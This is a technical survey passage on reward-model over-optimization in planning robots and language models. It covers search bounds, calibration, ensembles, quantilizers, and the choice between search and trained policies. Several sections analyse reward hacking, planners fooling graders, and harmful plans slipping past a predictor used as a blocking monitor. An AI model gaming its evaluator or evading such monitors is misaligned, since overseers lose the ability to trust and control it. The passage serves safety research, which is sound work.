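A correlation measured on the cloned policy's states can still overstate how well the reward model ranks proposals. Hard search takes the robot to other states, and the reward model ranked proposals even worse on those states in every setting where search did harm except HalfCheetah. A builder should therefore also measure the correlation on states the planner visits.

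### A bound on what the search can lose

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage from one decision. Give each of the $N$ proposals a weight $w_i$, with the weights averaging 1, so that no search means a weight of 1 for every plan. Let $J_i$ be the true return of plan $i$, $\hat J_i$ its score, and $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$ the error. The true gain from searching, $\Delta$, is the weighted average of the true returns minus their plain average. The predicted gain, $\hat\Delta$, is the same calculation with the scores. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

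$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,e_i = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e).$$

The second step subtracts the average error $\bar e$, which changes nothing because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

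Here $\sigma_e$ is the error spread, the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, and $s$ is the distance the search has moved from equal weights. If one plan out of 256 gets all the weight, its weight is 256 and the others are 0, so $s = \sqrt{255}$, or about 16. Dividing the weight equally among the best $k$ of $N$ plans gives $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$.

Suppose the 256 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the error spread is 0.5.

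| Weights | Distance | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |
| Best possible weights | 1.7 | 1.40 | 0.53 |

The weights in the last row have the same form as those in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic best-of-n, $w_i = \max\{0, (\hat J_i - c)/\lambda\}$, where $c$ is set so that the weights average 1. Bakshi and Bose prove that the guarantee is highest at the temperature $\lambda$ where $\lambda s$ equals the error spread. A program can check this condition from the weights alone.

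Drawing more plans and keeping only the best weakens the guarantee. With an error spread of 0.1, the best of 256 plans has a guaranteed gain of about 1.2. With 10,000 plans, the highest score rises only from 2.8 to about 3.9, while the distance rises to 100. The guaranteed gain therefore falls to about −6.

No gain can be certified once the error spread is as large as the spread of the scores, because the differences between the scores could then be nothing but error. By the same inequality, the predicted gain is at most $s$ times the spread of the scores, so the subtraction leaves nothing positive. Labels don't fix the scale of the scores, so the comparison has to put the true returns on the scores' scale. The error spread is then $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and true returns across the proposals, and a positive gain can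 be certified only if $\rho$ is above zero. At $\rho = 0.07$, the error spread is 99.8% of the scores' spread and the certifiable gain is tiny.

This is a worst case, in which the reward model overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight. Real errors are usually less damaging. Bakshi and Bose tested the best weights at 2,042 states, using the true error spread, and found no loss at any of them. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that plans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

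The bound also covers only the choice among proposals at one step. On the plate task, those choices added up to a gain over the episode, but the robot still lost because the first movement of a plan that looked good over 20 steps led to a worse outcome once the robot replanned.

### Calibrating the search on the planner's own proposals

A builder rarely knows the error spread. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 comparisons and use it to set the temperature.

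1. Run the planner and collect 100 pairs of its proposals, each pair from the same state.
2. Have an evaluator that is independent of the reward model's labels say which plan in each pair is better.
3. Find the share $c$ of pairs that the reward model orders the same way, and convert it to a correlation with $\hat\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\right)$. This formula assumes bell curves. A share of 75% gives 0.71, a share of 60% gives 0.31, and 50% gives 0.
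4. If the correlation is zero or negative, do not search.
5. Otherwise, at every step, score the 256 proposals with the average of five reward models. Multiply the standard deviation of these scores by $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ to estimate the error spread.
6. Adjust the temperature until $\lambda s$ equals that estimate, and execute the first movement of the weighted average.

With 100 pairs, the share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A useless reward model will therefore score 55% or more about one time in six, which gives an estimated correlation of at least 0.16 and permits some search. Using the low end of the confidence interval reduces this risk but also reduces the gain on tasks where search helps.

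The researchers calibrated five controllers for each task, mostly using the true returns to rank the pairs. The next table compares these controllers with other remedies, all using learned reward models. The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation of disagreement from the average of five scores.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
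| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Temperature set automatically, no calibration | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The calibrated controllers were the only ones that succeeded in every run on the arm. On the drawer with human labels, all five did not search. Bakshi and Bose call the method the safest they tested, but it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. On the plate it did worse than not searching (959 against 1,051), and on the window task it achieved only part of the gain available from search. Most of its benefit on the arm came from searching less. When the estimated correlation is zero, running the cloned policy itself would be better, since it scored 898 on the drawer against 852 for the average of the noisy proposals.

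Real labellers made the calibration less reliable. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The estimated correlation was too high because that person shared the reward model's mistakes and so could not reveal them. The other researcher's rankings led to almost no search, and the drawer opened every time. Both people also marked about 70% of the pairs as ties. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, so the share ordered correctly looked too high. After the first person's result was corrected for the ties, the drawer again opened in all 10 runs.

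### Ensembles and penalties for disagreement

If several reward models make different mistakes, a plan that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models for a language model's answers: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the true reward. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

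In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance did not lead to over-optimization. Using the plain average did when the labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

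Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members share one pretrained network and differ only in later training with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes more compute but produces more varied errors. Best-of-n summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

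Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against one of them, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

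Shared errors also make disagreement a poor measure of the error spread. Suppose five reward models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The error of their average still has a standard deviation of 0.92, but the standard deviation between the models is only about 0.45, roughly half as large. Using a hundred models would lower the real error only to 0.90. In the robot tasks, disagreement was smaller than the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

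Bakshi and Bose found that the cautious ensemble worked on the drawer with program labels but failed on the drawer with human labels and on the plate. They explain this using the reward model's score for the episode that the robot carried out. On the drawer with program labels, that score rose with harder search while the true return fell. The robot was reaching places that the models overrated and disagreed about. In the other two cases, the score fell too. The planner seems to have kept choosing plans that scored well for one step but scored worse when it replanned, and the models agreed on those plans. This interpretation is unproven but easy to check. If the score of executed episodes rises while the true return falls, a disagreement penalty is worth trying. If both fall, only a gentler search is likely to help.

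The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so it can differ between the models in an ensemble and from prompt to prompt. Taking the lowest of five scores then mostly picks the model with the lowest zero point, which can make the ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Labelling the plans that the search finds

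The most effective remedy on the drawer task was to collect labels from the planner's own episodes. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 ordinary comparisons, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 more pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were ordinary. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, with success in all 10 runs. This is better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 ordinary labels. Without the ensemble, the drawer stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs.

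*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of choosing comparisons for a planner like this. One searches an existing pool for pairs that differ from those already labelled and for which the current reward model's predictions are uncertain. The other adds new trajectories produced by planning with the current reward model. In simulation, both methods matched the labeller's preferences better than random choice did, with fewer questions.

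Uncertainty alone may not be a good guide to what needs labelling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random for language reward models. Ensemble disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake that all the members share, but a planner that exploits the mistake will produce examples of it.

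Labelling the planner's episodes requires running the flawed planner to collect them, which may be unsafe outside a simulator. The retrained reward model may also have new errors that the planner exploits, as happened with the repaired Go programs, so one round of labelling and retraining may not be enough. In this experiment, the program supplied the labels. A person might have marked many of the close pairs as ties, and those pairs matter most for planning.

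### How far the robot results carry

*Goodhart in the Planner* is a preprint submitted for publication. All its tasks are simulated and its reward models are small, mostly networks with two layers. Bakshi and Bose provided the labels for the human arm themselves, on two tasks. Most results are averages of 10 runs. They report that search made little difference on a button-pressing task. They checked a learned world model on only two tasks and a camera-based reward model on one. They disclose that they used an AI model for the experiment code, the derivations and much of the writing, and say they reviewed all of it. The central inequality is short enough to check by hand. The size of the losses on a real robot with a large reward model is unknown.

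### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on search that, unlike the calibrated rule, doesn't need an estimate of the reward model's error. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, for example the top 10%. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

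Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. If every action $a$ has some hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost can therefore rise at most tenfold:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where $D$ is the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's. If one plan in 10,000 from the base distribution scratches the cupboard, the quantilizer scratches it at most once in 1,000 decisions. A maximizer would do so every time if the scratching plan had the highest score.

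Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-ten also makes each answer at most ten times as likely, but when scores follow a bell curve, it averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for sampling from the top tenth.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the task gets harder. If only one plan in a million from the base distribution succeeds, a quantilizer has to sample from the top millionth to succeed reliably, and the expected harm may rise a millionfold.

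Taylor acknowledged that repeated decisions cause another problem. If harm adds up from step to step, the total still rises at most tenfold, but harm that depends on a combination of steps can rise much more. For example, if a cup falls only when the arm nudges it the same way three times in a row, and each nudge can become ten times as likely, the fall can become a thousand times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, so it handles only harm that adds up. A robot could instead apply the top-tenth rule once to complete plans, but it would then have to carry out the chosen plan without replanning.

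The score may also omit benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee weakens if the score can underrate good actions, and disappears if there is no limit on how much it can underrate them. Suppose the score omits a benefit of 10 in 90% of demonstrations and a harm of 90 in the other 10%. The omitted benefits and harms average to zero. But if the harmful demonstrations have the highest scores, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth will always pick a harmful one.

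Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. On Hopper, for example, the reward was for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned and fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true objective than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. On Hopper, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations also worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

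*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for an agent that may see false rewards in some states. The agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays near its choice. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, and 10 of those rewards are false and have a true value of 0, the agent's true reward averages at least 0.81 in the long run. A maximizer might settle in one of the 10 states with false rewards and earn no true reward. The paper's more general bound, which assumes less about the environment, is weak.

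For the drawer planner, a quantilizer's natural base distribution is the set of noisy proposals, most of which are worse than the plan they came from. Bakshi and Bose found that, on both HalfCheetah and the drawer, drawing a single plan according to the search weights did worse than averaging the plans, because averaging cancels much of the noise. A quantilizer over these proposals would have the same disadvantage. It would work better with complete plans sampled from a policy that already varies its behaviour sensibly.

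## Choosing between search and a trained policy

The designers of the drawer robot can use their reward model to search for a plan before every movement or to train a policy. A trained policy does not pick out overrated plans when it acts. But training strengthens any behavior the reward model scores highly, including behavior it overrates, and stores the result in a network's weights, where it is harder to find.

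### One reward model, two methods

In an ideal case, both methods lead to the same choices. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $r(a)$ is the score of action $a$, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

An MPPI planner weights its proposals by the same exponential, with its temperature in place of $\beta$.

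Suppose the starting policy pulls the handle 99% of the time and parks the arm in the far corner 1% of the time. A faulty reward model scores the pull 1 and the corner 6. With $\beta = 1$, the fully trained policy parks in the corner 60% of the time. A search at the same temperature picks one proposal according to the weights. It parks in the corner 53% of the time with 256 proposals and 9% of the time with ten. Ten proposals seldom include the corner, whereas training can build up the preference over many thousands of samples.

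Real training only approximates this policy. Most experiments that apply both methods to the same evaluator use language models. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain. Coste and colleagues found that only reinforcement learning needed a KL penalty in addition to a conservative ensemble of reward models. Training therefore seems at least as vulnerable to a flawed reward model as best-of-n, though the difference may partly reflect how long the training ran.

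There is less evidence from robots. Dream-MPC's search used the same reward predictor as the Dreamer policy it started from, but that predictor had no deliberate faults. Bakshi and Bose used faulty reward models, but their policy had learned from demonstrations rather than from those models. A more informative experiment would train a policy on their drawer reward model and stop when its average predicted reward matched the planner's. Any difference in true return would then come from the method, not from the amount of optimization.

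Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploited their scorers in 2026, so removing the search doesn't prevent exploitation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. A builder can apply this by keeping one evaluator out of both search and training and using it only for audits.

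### Reading, replacing and weakening the objective

The main reason to choose search is control. A planner's objective is a separate component, so a reviewer can test it on chosen states, log the score of every candidate, and see which part of the score determined an action. A policy network outputs only action probabilities, so a reviewer has to infer its objective from its behaviour.

This advantage is smaller when the objective is a large network. A reviewer can query a reward model with a billion weights but can't read it like a formula. If the planner scores compressed internal states, as MuZero does, even the inputs are hard to interpret.

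Replacing the objective is easier in a planner than in a trained policy. Lee and colleagues could swap ForeCritic into existing agents without changing the rest of each search, whereas a policy would have needed another training run. Replacing the objective can also matter more than enlarging the search. In an idealized model with normally distributed scores, they calculate that a judge that ranks 61.5% of pairs correctly needs 907 candidates to match a judge that ranks 79.4% correctly and sees eight.

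A builder can also weaken a search after deployment by raising its temperature. In the example with the corner, raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of parking there from 60% to 11%, if the planner draws enough proposals. A trained policy has no such setting, but a builder who kept the starting policy can blend it with the trained one. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each action, then rescaling, also gives 11%. The blend matches the weakened search exactly only for an ideally trained policy, so it needs testing on a real one. An operator who wants higher scores can also lower the planner's temperature, which strengthens the search without new safety tests.

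A planner predicts a return for its chosen plan, and a builder can compare that prediction with the actual return. A policy makes no such prediction. The critic from its training can run beside it and supply one, but the critic may have learned a different goal from the policy, as happened in CoinRun. The policy's one advantage here is that, if nobody updates it after training, the builder can test exactly the network that will run, whereas a planner's search can find a new exploit on any day it is in use.

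### LeCun's fixed cost function

Yann LeCun has long argued for agents with an explicit objective. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that uses a world model to find actions with a low predicted cost. Minimizing cost is like maximizing reward.

The cost has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost measures the agent's present "discomfort" as a single number. For a robot, it might rise with a low battery, a dangerous temperature or excessive force on the arm. It can also include terms for the designers' goals. The paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that learning can't change the agent's basic drives. The critic predicts the intrinsic cost of future states, much as a value function predicts reward.

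LeCun still expects engineering to make such agents safe. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak protection systems, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, 2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar view. Part of his confidence comes from his view that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, which he expressed in a talk covered by Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). The limits of language models are no reason to expect the more capable planners he wants to build to be safe.

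Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of the architecture but argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. The paper's examples of drives include hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable robot penalized for a low battery would do better if nobody could stop it from recharging, so it has a reason to gain control over its power supply. Byrnes argues that removing these three drives would not be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar reasons to seek control.

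To make agents kind, LeCun suggests costs that make human company, praise and joy pleasant for the agent. Byrnes works out one way to do this. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

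The network then has to rate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict those ratings for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner will tend to choose whatever either one overrates. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits a film of happy people until certain textures make it score higher than any real scene. Freezing the network prevents drift, but the network would still overrate those textures.

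Byrnes acknowledges that he is guessing at details LeCun's paper leaves out. He claims the problem is unsolved, not unsolvable, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds with changes to LeCun's architecture that might address it. The objection matters little for the drawer robot, whose designers can write a reasonable cost from a position sensor and a force limit. It matters much more for an agent that is supposed to care about people and can think of plans its designers never considered. LeCun's paper also rules out external changes to the intrinsic cost. Taken literally, that removes designers' ability to correct the objective, one of the main advantages of search.

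### Turner's objection to plan evaluators

Turner argued in 2022 against designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them. If the proposer aims only for a high grade, it can succeed by fooling the grader. The two parts therefore work against each other, and a better grader doesn't change what the proposer is trying to do.

He illustrates this with two versions of a schoolboy whose mother wants him to work hard. One boy wants to do whatever his mental model of his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. At first both boys study. As the approval-seeking boy gets smarter, he notices that his model of his mother scores plans higher when they involve a gym teacher she is attracted to. As he gets smarter still, he finds stranger plans with even higher scores. The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such plans.

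The approval-seeking boy doesn't need to deceive his actual mother, because he exploits his own model of her. The objection is therefore separate from reward tampering, and current-reward-function optimization doesn't answer it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

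He considers an exhaustive search the worst case. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, so there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. If one in a trillion completely fools the evaluator, there are 100 million such plans, and an exhaustive search will always choose one of them. Over a million decisions, a planner that draws 256 random plans for each decision would have only about a 0.03% chance of drawing even one that fools the evaluator.

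Bounded search therefore protects well against extreme but very rare errors, as long as the proposals are random. Planners that refine their proposals over several rounds, or follow the gradient of the score, can reach plans that random draws would almost never include. A small search also doesn't help when errors are common. In Bakshi and Bose's simulations, 256 proposals were enough to keep the drawer shut.

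Turner objects to systems in which the evaluation is the main or only thing being maximized. The drawer planner is one such system, although its search is small. Turner does not have in mind someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun, and he expects little trouble when an agent has only a small set of possible actions.

Critics replied that a trained goal can go wrong too. Training meant to make a boy value hard work might make him value difficulty instead, so that he enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. He would use all his intelligence to pursue the wrong goal, even with no grader to fool. They added that the safety of choosing among only two or three plans depends on where those plans came from.

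Other replies argue that the grader could be better. Turner's examples mostly use a simple grader that never improves and sees only the finished plan. Designers could show the grader the reasoning behind the plan, have it combine many separate criteria, and improve it as the proposer improves. Turner doubts that checking a plan remains easier than producing one if the proposer knows how the grader works. The calculation by Lee and colleagues shows how much a better grader can help, but it doesn't include a proposer that tries to fool the grader.

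Turner concedes that the boy who wants to work hard can also make terrible mistakes. For example, the boy might read that brain surgery improves concentration and ask a friend to operate on him. But Turner says this boy would want to avoid such a mistake, while the approval-seeking boy looks for whatever raises the score. Turner also thinks that values can be somewhat imperfect without causing disaster, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin an exhaustive search.

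Designers can write a planner's objective, but they can't directly specify a trained policy's values and have to find out after training what it pursues. Turner has separately argued that reward need not become a trained network's goal. If so, the policy may not exploit every flaw in the score, but it also may not pursue what the designers wanted. Although his objection is a good reason to limit search, it doesn't show that training a policy on the same flawed evaluator is safer, because training also reinforces behaviour that fools the evaluator.

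### Unfamiliar situations

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, describes the choice in terms borrowed from statistics. A direct optimizer solves each problem $x$ when it arises:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a R(x,a).$$

An amortized optimizer first learns from many problems $x_i$ and their solutions $a_i$:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\,a_i\big).$$

Here $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $L$ measures how far its output is from the known solution. A planner is a direct optimizer, and an ordinary trained policy is an amortized one.

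With more computation, a direct optimizer such as a planner gets closer to the action that maximizes $R$, even if that action is unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized optimizer such as a trained policy gets better at reproducing the pattern of solutions in its data. Millidge concludes that a planner's behaviour can change without limit as its search grows, but a policy is likely to stay close to what it did in training. He therefore expects amortized systems to be much safer overall, although he is uncertain how future AI will be built.

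Repeating behaviour learned in training isn't always safe. In CoinRun, the trained agents went past the moved coin out of habit, while a planner with a correct reward predictor and a long enough search would have collected it. But a trained policy is the better choice with the reward model that overrates the far corner, because a policy that never visited that corner in training has no tendency to go there.

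In a new situation, search depends on the evaluator's scores, while a policy depends on behavior learned in training. The safer choice depends on which of these generalizes better beyond the training data, and a builder can test this by running both systems in deliberately altered environments. Millidge points out that with a policy, designers have to get the training data right as well as the reward function. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the policy generates much of its own data, including examples of any exploits it happens to find.

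### Systems that do both

Most planners already contain a trained policy. LeCun's agent has a slow mode that plans and a fast mode that acts from a policy. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) describes "compiling" the slow mode into the fast one. The planner finds good actions, and the policy is trained to reproduce them. The policy can then act alone or supply the starting point for the next search. MuZero and BMPC also train their policies on search results.

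Training on search results can defeat a limit on the search. Suppose the designers allow only best-of-4, train the policy to copy the winners, and repeat. If the copying is exact and scores never tie, the chance that an action scores below the $u$-quantile of the original policy's scores is $u^4$ after one round, $u^{16}$ after two and $u^{1024}$ after five. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024. A reviewer who checked the log of any single search would see a KL divergence of at most 0.64, but the policy would have moved 5.93 from the original. Reviewers should therefore measure the distance from the original policy, not from the latest version.

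A trained policy can make the same choices as a planner without searching. Lee and colleagues prove that a selector that chooses directly can match the decision probabilities of any selector that first imagines the outcome from the same inputs. They note that a selector trained to copy such decisions also copies the mistakes.

These copied mistakes can remain after designers correct the evaluator. Suppose the drawer robot's policy has learned from a faulty planner to propose the corner 90% of the time, and the designers then correct the reward model. With 16 proposals, the chance that at least one avoids the corner is 81%, but with four it is only 34%. Limiting the number of proposals is usually the cautious choice, but here it gives the old mistake more influence. After correcting an evaluator, designers need to retrain the policy that supplies the proposals or go back to an earlier one.

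A network can also learn to search internally, like the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, which played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Researchers found plans represented in the agent's internal activity, and altering these plans changed its behaviour. The agent also benefited from extra computation before it moved.

Millidge thought that networks that process each input in a fixed number of steps would have difficulty learning powerful internal search. The Sokoban agent has a recurrent network, which applies the same computation repeatedly, so it doesn't contradict him. He also described how a language model could get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

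Strong play alone doesn't show that a policy searches internally. The chess network trained by Monroe and colleagues may have memorized good patterns, learned to look ahead, or both. A builder can check whether a policy plays better with more computation time. If it does, it may be searching internally, and the builder should be as careful with it as with a planner, because the builder can't log a visible score or cap the number of proposals.

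### A predictor that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third option called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. Someone in the kitchen could ask how likely a movement is to open the drawer or scratch the cupboard, and then decide what to do.

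Bengio and colleagues' proposal includes using the predictor alongside planners. The predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is above a set limit. The proposal would also restrict the agents themselves by narrowing their knowledge, limiting the actions they can take or shortening their planning horizon.

They expect the predictor to get safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring it closer to that solution. The objective would also not depend on how the predictor's answers affect the world, because otherwise the predictor could become more accurate by making its forecasts come true, for example by publishing a forecast that changes an election. As a further precaution, the predictor can answer as if it did not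 exist or had no effect on the world.

One objection is that anyone can turn such a predictor into a planner. A short program could use it to estimate the chance of success for each of 256 movements, then carry out the one with the highest estimate. The predictor has no goal, but the combined system would favour movements whose chances the predictor overestimates, just as the drawer planner does.

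Blocking harmful actions is also harder when a planner chooses the actions. Suppose the predictor has a 99% chance of catching each harmful plan, independently of the others, and ten of the planner's 256 proposals are harmful but score higher than the rest. The chance that the predictor misses at least one is about 10%, and the planner then picks a harmful plan. Over twenty such decisions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 87%. Training the agent on the predictor's outputs could make this worse, because it would reward the agent for finding harmful plans that the predictor misses.

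The argument about a single best solution applies in the limit of training. A developer with a finite budget gets an approximation, which may be wrong about the unusual plans that matter most. Answers that describe a world without the predictor can also mislead, because people may act on them. For example, if drivers all hear a forecast that one road will be clear, they may fill it. Bengio and colleagues discuss limited computing resources and how agency might emerge in the predictor. One of their precautions is to give it no persistent memory.

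The proposal suits tasks where people need an answer and can take the action themselves, such as choosing which experiment to run. It is less useful for a robot that has to move twenty times a second, since no person could approve each movement. Such a robot still needs a planner or a policy, and the predictor can only act as a filter.

### Conditions that favour each choice

The table assumes that the builder can measure true outcomes on at least a small set of test cases.

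| Condition | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rule gives the reward, and the rules of the environment are known | Search | More search usually brings the choice closer to the real reward |
| Designers expect to correct the objective after deployment | Search, with the value function and proposals retrained after each correction | A new objective affects the next decision |
| The environment will change, and the evaluator passes tests in the new conditions | Search | A policy may keep its old habits |
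| The evaluator is reliable on ordinary behaviour but untested on unusual plans | A trained policy held close to its starting point, or a search over a few of a trusted policy's proposals | Both stay near behaviour the evaluator can judge |
| The system has very little time or computation per decision | Trained policy | It acts in a single pass |
| The system will do a narrow task in conditions that tests can cover | Trained policy without further updates | The builder can test the exact network that will run |
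| The evaluator ranks the planner's own proposals no better than chance | Neither; imitate good demonstrations | Search and training would both optimize errors |
| The policy trains on the results of its own searches | Treat the whole process as search | A small search repeated many times can add up to a very large one |
| The policy improves when it has more time to compute | Test it as carefully as a planner | It may be searching internally without a visible objective |
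| People need a forecast and can take the action themselves | A predictor that doesn't act | Nothing has to maximize a score automatically |
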